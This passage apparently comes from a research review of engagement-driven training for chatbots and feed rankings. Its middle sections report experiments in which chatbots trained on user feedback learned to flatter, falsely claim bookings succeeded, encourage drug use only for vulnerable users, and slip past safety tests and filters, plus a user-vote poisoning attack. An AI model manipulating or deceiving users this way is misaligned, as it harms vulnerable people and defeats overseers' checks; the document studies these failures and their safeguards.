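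These changes are consistent with engagement training favouring warmth, but they don't establish that users' reactions caused the shift. Just over half of the rise in positive sentiment came before the public launch, when Meta relied mainly on its raters. Positive sentiment is also different from sycophancy, since a cheerful character can still disagree with a bad plan and a gloomy one can tell users their worst suspicions are right. Less preaching may only make a chatbot more pleasant, but it could also mean the chatbot objects less often when it should.

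The figures for emoji are inconsistent. Nie and colleagues write that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and that Meta then reduced it by changing its guidelines for raters and its training data. But their detailed results show emoji in 28% of replies from version 1 and 17% from version 12.

A separate experiment on emoji suggests that not every change in style comes from the reward. Meta removed all emoji from replies before the preference model scored them, so emoji could not directly raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and training amplified this copying. Meta therefore began to clean up its training conversations as well as the reward.

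The paper gives no figures for hostile, inflammatory or politically extreme replies. Meta says that it used safety filters and had people try to provoke harmful replies before each release, but it does not report how often the versions failed. The study also did not measure loneliness, dependence or other effects on users' welfare. Its A/B tests lasted only a week, so they can't show whether people tired of the more engaging versions.

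### Manipulation of vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked directly for harmful behaviour. They used simulated users because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They began with a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training and almost always behaved acceptably.

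In most tests, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that raises the probability of liked replies and lowers that of disliked ones. They repeated the conversations and training with each new version of the chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

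Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four types of conversation:

- When users described a struggle with drugs, violence or theft and wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed because of a technical error that users couldn't see, it learned to claim success or to talk them out of booking.
- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling, it learned to leave out the dangers.
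- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues found similar results with larger models made by Google, so the behaviour was not a quirk of one small chatbot.

In these first tests, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies. That is plausible for the booking errors, since nobody could see them, but unrealistic for conversations about addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style test with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and appropriate advice to everyone else.

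The chatbot could distinguish the two groups because each conversation included a short profile of the user. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or easily influenced, but the result did not depend on this exact wording. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could have similar information.

An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful replies 9 and helpful ones 4, while other users rate harmful replies 2 and helpful ones 8.

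| Strategy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Harm everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Harm only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest average rating, so training favours it over helping everyone. But the average rises by only 0.1, so a company watching the overall rating would have little reason to notice the change.

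Standard safety tests did not reliably detect the change either. Even when all users rewarded harmful replies, training often did not change the chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users did, its scores were the same as before training. The tests did not include the kinds of users and conversations that triggered the harmful behaviour.

### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

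Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers then used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a detailed set of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. In another version, they used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

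Filtering failed in two ways. In the conversations about therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained. In the other settings, the filter missed much of the harm. With bookings, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This discouragement is harder to detect than a false claim, which the user would discover on arriving without a ticket.

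Reading the chatbot's reasoning is also an unreliable safeguard. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

This study is strong evidence that training on flawed feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how common this would be in practice. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, and real people with an addiction might resent a chatbot that encouraged the addiction. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice test had a good experience if they took the risky action, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. In exploratory tests, optimising over conversations of up to ten turns did not significantly increase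 the harm, but the training was too unstable to show what a better method would do.

### Training models to win over an audience

Chatbots usually reply to one person, but companies, politicians and influencers also use language models to write for the public. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Their results are relevant to provocative content because a speech, like a post in a feed, has to win over an audience.

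The experiments used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, politician or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose between the messages. Some of the biographies described film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou tried two ways of training on these choices. One trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what audience members would think about each message. In both cases, they told the models to stay faithful to the facts.

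They then used another language model to look for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, politicians or news stories. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
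| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |

The study's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This result covers only Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Winning more approval did not always require less accuracy. The simulated audience also liked Llama's posts more after training, but the number containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57.

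The measure of disinformation is also crude. It flags posts that contain a number not in the source article. In one of El and Zou's examples, a post gave the death toll in a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. That is an error, but the measure would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss an invented quotation or a false accusation.

Posts encouraging harmful acts became more common for both models, but the numbers were very small, rising from about 16 posts to 19 for Qwen and from 10 to 14 for Llama. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, these posts became slightly less common on average. With this audience, disinformation in speeches did not increase on average. In social media posts, disinformation rose for Qwen when it was trained with text feedback, but fell for Qwen with the other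 training method and for Llama with both.

Populist language rose more consistently, increasing for both models, both training methods and both audiences. One speech changed from describing a candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left". The increases were modest, at about 1 to 6 percentage points. The test checked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which can be divisive but don't necessarily express hatred or an extreme political position.

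The abstract makes some of the trade-offs look more direct than they were. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0% figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The sales figure comes from Llama trained only to imitate the preferred pitches, for which misleading claims rose by 5.7%.

El and Zou tested only sales pitches on real people, not political speeches or social media posts. In 925 choices, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated audience. This is useful evidence that training on simulated customers can produce text that real people like. But only 38 people made those choices, and the statistical test treated repeated choices by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The experiment also can't show whether people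 preferred the misleading claims or better writing.

### Whether people prefer and return to flattery

Training on user reactions will produce sycophancy only if people reward it. Williams and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others as evidence that people may approve of replies that support their existing beliefs. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human judgements could teach a model to persuade people that its wrong answers were right. This required only that people were poor at spotting mistakes, whether or not they enjoyed flattery.

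Myra Cheng and colleagues tested people's preferences more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, people read replies about personal conflicts, and in one of the experiments they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

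People preferred replies that made them less likely to resolve a conflict, which suggests that ratings may be a poor guide to users' interests. Some participants may have been in the right, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups because participants were assigned at random.

Willingness to use a chatbot again is different from actually returning. Chai measured real return visits but not flattery. OpenAI employees' account of GPT-4o's version HH links flattery to return visits, but that version differed from others in more than its flattery. A better test would randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic versions of the same chatbot for several months, then compare how often they returned and how their decisions turned out.

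### Which replies engagement training favours

The evidence is strongest for flattery because it comes from several kinds of sources. People in controlled experiments preferred sycophantic replies, Meta found that its thumbs-up predictions were higher for such replies, and OpenAI released a sycophantic model after training on users' ratings. It is fairly well established that training on user feedback increases flattery, but none of these sources gives a reliable estimate of how much a given weight on that feedback increases it.

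The evidence on warmth is weaker. Meta's characters became more positive as the company trained them to be engaging, but Meta also changed many other things between versions and never compared a warmer character with an otherwise identical one. A warmer tone may also be good for users, so it does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

Targeted manipulation is well demonstrated in simulations, where researchers could inspect the chatbot's behaviour towards each type of user. There is no comparable experiment on a commercial chatbot. Overall ratings and standard safety tests can both miss such manipulation, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

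The idea that engagement training makes chatbots generally hostile has the least support. Neither company measured hostility, and the most consistent result from El and Zou concerns populist phrases, not abuse. There is also reason to expect chatbots to differ from feeds, where an insulting post can gain engagement from angry replies by the people it attacks. A chatbot that insults its user is likely to lose that user's approval. It can gain more approval by attacking people the user already dislikes, and the simulated political conversations that end in agreement with extreme views suggest this.

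## Surveys of what users want and tests of other rankings

A company that wants to know what people value can ask them instead of watching what they click. For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 people who matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and negative content tended to go viral, but that platforms should not amplify divisive content.

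People's opinions about what should go viral can differ from their personal tastes. Someone may think celebrity gossip gets too much attention and still enjoy reading it. It is also easier to reject a whole category than a particular post. But even when Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, people did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for them.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a feed with what they clicked on. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to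 reliable news, fact-checks and science than to unreliable news, conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages, but showed no such preference in their clicks.

Kim and colleagues' study doesn't establish how common the gap is. They wanted to interview people who had one, so they excluded those who did not, and their final sample was 20 participants. Only four of the 38 people who reached that stage had no gap, but the definition was broad. People counted as having a gap if they reacted to at least one low-quality post and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. Half the posts were low-quality, and the average post got only 1.25 coins, so a single stray "like" could be enough to qualify someone.

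In the interviews, participants chose a fictional young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged an ideal news feed for them from 15 posts. These feeds differed more from a ranking of the same posts by total engagement than random selections did. They put reliable sources near the top and mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did. Milli and colleagues' re-ranking had suggested that ranking by stated preference might create echo chambers, but Kim and colleagues take this mix as a sign that it doesn't have to. However, the 15 posts were already politically mixed, and people may be more willing to recommend balanced news to someone else than to read it themselves.

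### Do people mean what they say?

People lose nothing by giving an inaccurate survey answer, and most would rather appear thoughtful than admit they enjoy a quarrel. By this argument, clicks are better evidence of what people want. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look respectable by asking participants to design a feed for someone else. That makes it easier to be frank, but it changes the question from what people want to what they think a young voter ought to see.

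Four of the 20 participants arranged their feeds much as an engagement ranking would. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts. People's sincere preferences may therefore be a poor basis for a ranking if they can't recognise the content they want.

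Clicks can also be a poor guide to what users want. One participant liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many similar, unwanted posts. Research on toxic posts by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also provides some evidence from choices with money at stake. People seemed to demand more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which is hard to explain as a wish to look respectable.

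The objection applies more to broad questions about what platforms should promote than to questions about posts that people have just read. If people ask for calmer or more informative feeds only to make a good impression, they should enjoy and use those feeds less once they get them. Experiments with other rankings can test this prediction.

### Ranking by values that users choose

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people decide which values their feed should promote. They used the same list of 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues had used to study X's ranking. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program adds up the products:

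score = Σ (user's weight for the value × strength of the value in the post)

This is a weighted sum, like the engagement formula, but with values in place of predicted actions. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post about a food bank that rates 5 for caring and 0 for power scores 5. A politician's boast that rates 1 for caring and 6 for power scores −2.

The method may not reduce provocative content. A furious post about the neglect of hospital patients might score 5 for caring and rank alongside the food bank post. Someone who wants to see less anger would need a ranking that measures anger.

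Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the feeds they had asked for. In their first experiment, 141 users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then re-ranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's most important values, and showed the new ranking and X's ranking side by side, without labels. People identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52% of cases.

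In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They identified their feed 73% of the time when they had changed one slider, but only about 62% of the time when they had changed more than one. By the same calculation, those who had changed more than one recognised their feed less than a quarter of the time. Some people who could adjust all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others were frustrated at having only two or five.

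When participants could use all 19 sliders, the order of posts in their feeds was almost unrelated to X's. Any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feeds, while the biggest increases in the feeds people designed were in posts about caring, equality and other people's welfare.

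These experiments do not estimate how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking posts this way. Each took place in a single session, and people who were paid to compare two feeds might not choose the worthier one when they are tired at the end of the day. The method also re-ranked only posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected. A company that ranked all its posts by users' values could change feeds more, and so might lose or gain more engagement.

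Letting users set the weights gives them only partial control over which values the ranking promotes. The researchers chose the list of values, and the language model's ratings determine what counts as an expression of each one. Those ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that such models may favour Western values. A platform or government could also set the weights to promote its own values.

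Users who control their feeds may shut out everything they disagree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is typical in the population, or adding posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Either would return some control to the platform.

### Reducing the influence of extreme accounts

A ranking can also change whose posts people see. William Brady and colleagues' Bluesky experiment tested a feed they call "diversified extremity" alongside engagement-based and chronological feeds. It reduces the influence of prolific, politically extreme users whom engagement rankings tend to amplify. This targets much the same imbalance that active minorities produce in D'Ignazi and colleagues' model.

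In a simplified example with invented numbers, five accounts in a network of 100 post 40 times a day and the other 95 post once. The five supply 200 of the 295 daily posts, or 68%. If the feed shows no more than two posts a day from any account, their share falls to 10 out of 105, or just under 10%, without the program evaluating the content of posts.

The researchers' diversified feed consistently exposed people to fewer toxic posts and less moral outrage than the engagement-based feed did, according to Northwestern University. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This is evidence against the prediction that people would find a calmer feed dull.

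It is less clear why toxicity fell. Northwestern describes the design as making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published in Kellogg Insight by the university's business school, instead reports that the design made no decisions about content and only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement rankings overamplify. A fall in toxicity would be expected if the ranking penalised toxic posts directly, but otherwise it is good evidence that a small number of accounts supply much of the toxicity in people's feeds.

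Kellogg Insight also contradicts Northwestern's account of how the engagement-based feed affected users' view of what others tolerate. It reports that users underestimated, rather than overestimated, their network's tolerance of toxic posts. This version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract criticism and readers take the fighting as a sign of disapproval. If Kellogg Insight is right, this experiment does not support the worry that engagement ranking encourages abuse by making it look acceptable.

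Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new design did not bore people into leaving. One reason may be that hardly anyone in the study reacted to toxic or highly emotional posts, since most such reactions come from small groups of users. However, neither university account gives figures for time spent, which matters more to advertisers than enjoyment does. Brady argues that pursuing short-term engagement is reaching diminishing returns because people have begun to use social media less. That could make enjoyment more valuable to companies, but the experiment did not test this.

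Northwestern reports that the chronological feed also gave people a positive experience and less contentious content, so a company would want to know what the more complicated design adds. One possible advantage is that it limits the reach of frequent posters, whom a chronological feed favours. But a rule based only on the number of posts would also hide accounts that post frequently without being extreme, including news agencies such as Reuters.

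### How bridging works

Engagement ranking can place a post highly for one group no matter how much another group dislikes it. The simplest version of bridging, which Ovadya and Thorburn call "diverse approval", puts a post that both sides like at the top. Bridging aims to help people understand and trust each other even while they continue to disagree.

X uses this idea in Community Notes, a system in which users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik and colleagues described its rating model in 2022, when it was called Birdwatch. The model explains each rating as a sum:

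predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates each viewpoint from patterns in the ratings alone, giving similar numbers to people who tend to approve of the same notes. If a note is popular only with people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for its popularity. The helpfulness term captures the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and X publishes a note as helpful only if this term is high enough.

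Suppose 80% of raters are on side L and 20% are on side R. Note A appeals mainly to L, while note B has moderate support on both sides.

| | Approval from L | Approval from R | Raw average | Average with sides balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The raw average favours A because L has four times as many raters. Once both sides count equally, B wins.

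The model gives the same result. For simplicity, this example leaves out the overall average and differences in leniency, and gives L raters a viewpoint of 1 and R raters −1. Note A then has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for L and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for R. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0. The real program has to estimate these numbers from incomplete ratings, so its results are less tidy.

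Bridging does not require equal approval. A third note with 95% approval from L and 50% from R would have a helpfulness of 0.725 and rank above note B. A stricter rule, which scores each note by the lower of its two approval rates, would rank B higher, by 60% to 50%. Two systems described as bridging can therefore rank the same notes differently.

Broad approval is also different from accuracy. Note A might be correct but embarrassing to R's supporters, while note B might be vague and offend nobody. When bridging ranks a whole feed, the same preference for broad approval could favour posts about kittens over arguments about abortion. Comparing political posts only with other political posts could avoid this, but a minority with an unpopular but justified complaint could still lose visibility.

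Bridging also gives people a new measure to game. Suppose the example has 1,000 raters, 200 of them on side R. If 58 fake accounts pass as R supporters and approve note A, its approval on that side rises from 10% to just over 30%. Note A's balanced average then passes 60%, and it beats note B. In the raw average, B would need 539 extra approvals to overtake A. Balancing the sides gives more power to each member of the smaller side, and therefore to anyone who can impersonate one. Impersonators would first have to build a convincing rating history, which makes the attack slower and easier to detect.

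### Tests of bridging and other "prosocial" rankings

By definition, optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement. Ovadya and Thorburn describe how far the two conflict as an open question. The largest test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five rankings with the platforms' own. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. The test included 9,386 American desktop users, some of them in a control group, and ran between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension applied the five rankings to users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds.

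The effects on affective polarization are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less polarization.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
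| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. That change is small, but the gap in the United States has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year.

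The estimate is uncertain. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. All five estimates for polarization were in the same direction, but they are not independent because they share a control group. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted them.

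The new rankings reduced average active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that improving a feed for society need not always hurt the business. The result for X is good evidence for this, since it suggests that X's own ranking could have been getting more of these users' time. The results for Facebook and Reddit suggest a small loss of revenue, unless advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed.

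Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's simple example, had the opposite pattern, reducing time spent on X but having no significant effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit. It was also not a full test of bridging by real approval. Unlike Community Notes, which uses ratings from people, it used a language model to predict how interesting an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions.

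The new rankings also made people's experience of social media slightly worse overall. Stray and colleagues asked whether participants had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. A combined index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The fall was largest for Add News, at 0.068, and Challenging Stereotypes, at 0.064. Both inserted posts from accounts users did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking only changed the order of posts and did not significantly worsen people's experience.

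That result partly supports the view that people ask for worthier feeds than the ones they enjoy. More news reduced affective polarization, but the people who received it reported worse experiences and did not score significantly better on a test of recent news. Moving toxic posts down also reduced polarization, but it did not significantly worsen users' experience, and people on Bluesky similarly enjoyed a less toxic feed.

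Smaller experiments have also produced mixed results for bridging. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which a bridging feed sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. A different ranking, called an "intelligence" algorithm, made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement-based or random ranking did. A company might therefore have to choose between agreement and accuracy, or combine the two designs.

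*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side, and led people to overestimate how normal such posts were. A bridging ranking reduced these posts, but led people to underestimate how normal some of them were. A calmer feed can therefore also mislead people about what others think, for example by hiding widespread anger about a real injustice.

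### Survey answers and other signals of quality

A platform can keep its engagement formula and add signals that do not depend on engagement, such as survey answers. It asks a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, trains a model to predict the answers for other posts, and adds the prediction to each post's score. YouTube's star ratings, for example, could be used to train such a model.

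In the earlier invented example, a pleasant post has an engagement score of 0.15 and a provocative one has a score of 0.32. Suppose 60% of viewers would call the pleasant post worth their time, compared with 30% for the provocative one. If the ranking adds the predicted survey answer with a weight of 1, the scores become 0.75 and 0.62, and the pleasant post ranks higher. With any weight below about 0.57, the provocative post would still rank higher. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses survey answers while giving them too little weight to change the order.

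Surveys about single posts also miss qualities of the feed as a whole. Someone may like each of ten posts from their own political side and still want a more balanced set. This could help explain why Milli and colleagues' re-ranking showed fewer posts from political opponents, while the participants who arranged whole feeds for Kim and colleagues kept a mixture. But asking about whole feeds gives a company less information about which posts to change.

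Ratings of sources, such as those behind Add News, are cheaper than surveys because a company can apply one rating to every post from an outlet. They are also less precise, since an outlet's rating may not match the quality of a particular article. They also give considerable power to whoever does the rating, especially when most of the low-rated outlets are on one political side.

Ranking posts with software that scores their text for good qualities can fail in the same way as ranking by engagement. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but removed that measure because it mostly picked out long comments. On a platform that used it, people could have gained visibility by padding their posts. The researchers also dropped measures of profanity and sexual content because these too often penalised constructive comments. They found both problems before anyone had a reason to exploit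 them. Creators whose income depends on a measure would have that reason, so one that works well in a six-month experiment may work less well after that.

Using several signals makes a ranking harder to manipulate, because a post padded to look thoughtful may still do badly in surveys. A company also has to check the signals regularly against something it does not use for ranking, such as users' later judgements of a random sample of posts.

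Better signals make little difference if the company still chooses which changes to launch by their effect on engagement, as Zuckerberg did when he set limits on changes to downstream MSI. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that engagement often dominates such decisions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study raised the same problem and suggested subscriptions to fund better feeds, or incentives for advertisers to appear beside reliable content. Subscriptions would reduce a company's need to sell attention, but people who could not afford them might still get the provocative feed.

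### Giving users control of their feeds

Controls let people say what they want without waiting for a survey. Bluesky users can subscribe to feeds that other people designed, and Mastodon users can join an independently run server whose rules they like. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study suggested a slider for how varied a feed should be, a way to sort posts by reliability and a choice between ranking algorithms. One participant pointed out that platforms already offer some controls but hide them in settings.

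Adjusting a feed's controls is a more deliberate kind of behaviour than pausing on an angry video, so it can reveal a considered preference that clicks don't show. Controls can also settle some disagreements about values without imposing a single answer on everyone, since one person can ask for fewer political arguments while another keeps them.

However, people often struggle to use controls or predict their effects. For example, most people who changed several of the value sliders apparently could not tell the resulting feed from X's usual one. A simple choice between a few well-explained feeds may give people more real control than 19 sliders.

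Controls also do little for people who never use them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that "people might not care". Most of the benefit would then go to users who already think about what they read, while the default ranking would continue to shape everyone else's feed. If most of a creator's audience stayed on an engagement ranking, provocative posts would still be rewarded, and they could reach people who had chosen a different feed. A company that changed its default would affect many more people, but it would also have to decide for them what a good feed is.

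## Safeguards for chatbots and legal rules on engagement-driven design

Developers can add safeguards when they collect users' feedback, combine it with other signals, adjust the model and decide whether to release it. Safeguards at different stages address different failures. For example, filtering out trolls could keep a chatbot from learning from organised abuse, but it would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, because most of the people who rewarded it were presumably sincere.

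### Filtering out hostile users

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They trained a small program to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using about ten labelled messages from each simulated user. Half the users were helpful, and the other half were trolls, usually set to give the wrong label 80% of the time.

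To find the trolls, the researchers trained the program on part of the data and compared its predictions for the rest with the users' labels. They then removed the messages whose labels differed from the predictions, all messages from users whose labels differed too often, or both.

Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to repeat themselves. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time. It will disagree with a helpful user on 20% of messages and with a troll on 68%, so one disagreement is weak evidence of trolling. But by removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten messages, the developer would remove about 94% of trolls and only 3% of helpful users.

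The table shows how often the final program mislabelled new messages. Without any trolls, the error rate was 4%.

| Filter | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls. Removing only whole users threw away the correct labels that part-time trolls supplied. But all three filters made things worse against "gaslight" trolls, who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. The program had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so it had little basis for flagging those users as unreliable.

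The researchers also tested filters on messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Paid workers judged 31% of the messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Again, a filter that considered each user's other messages found trolls more accurately than one that judged each message separately. However, the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered data, so their results don't show how much safer filtering would make its replies.

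*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user could make lasting changes to a feedback-trained model using only prompts and votes. An attacker may therefore not need many accounts, so limiting how much any one account can affect training would be a sensible addition to filtering.

Filters can also remove honest users. Someone who often disagrees with the program may be a troll, but may also speak a dialect or hold a minority view that the program handles badly.

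### Limiting the weight of users' ratings

Sincere users can also reward bad replies, so a developer may need to give their reactions less weight than the judgements of trained raters. Raters can follow written guidelines and check facts, and they have less reason to enjoy praise directed at the user.

A signal with a small weight can still have a large influence if its values vary widely. Suppose a developer gives raters' scores 80% of the weight and users' ratings 20%. If raters' scores typically vary by 0.1 between possible replies and users' ratings by 0.5, the weighted differences are about 0.08 for raters and 0.10 for users, so users have more influence over which reply scores highest. The developer can avoid this by rescaling the two signals to vary by similar amounts before combining them.

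The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update's problems partly on a weakened primary reward, and Meta kept its predictions of users' reactions out of reinforcement learning because those predictions favoured flattery. But raters make mistakes too, and Meta's version 12 failed even though it learned mainly from raters' preferences.

A lower weight may also fail to protect a small group of vulnerable users. Raters who see only ordinary conversations won't penalise a chatbot that behaves badly only towards people who reward it for doing so. They would need to review conversations with those people as well.

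### Penalising drift from a reference model

Developers can also limit how far training moves a chatbot away from an earlier version, called the reference model. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

training score = reward − β × log(probability of the reply now / probability under the reference model)

The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when training makes a reply much more common than before. It mainly addresses the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a chatbot learns to give unusual replies that the reward model scores wrongly.

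Suppose that the reference model flatters users in 5% of its replies, and that a flattering reply earns 0.5 more reward than an honest one. If training finds the highest average score, the share of flattering replies becomes:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The penalty slows the shift towards flattery without correcting the reward that causes it. It would slow an improvement in honesty just as much. If a developer starts each update from the latest release, the model can also drift a long way in small steps. With β at 0.5 and a new reference model each time, flattery would rise from 5% to 13% after the first update, 28% after the second and 51% after the third.

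Experiments suggest similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a drift penalty worked much like stopping training early, and did not produce a better result for the same amount of drift. Williams and colleagues used a training method that also compares replies with a reference model, but their chatbots learned to manipulate people anyway. A penalty is therefore most useful for giving developers time to notice a bad reward before it does much damage.

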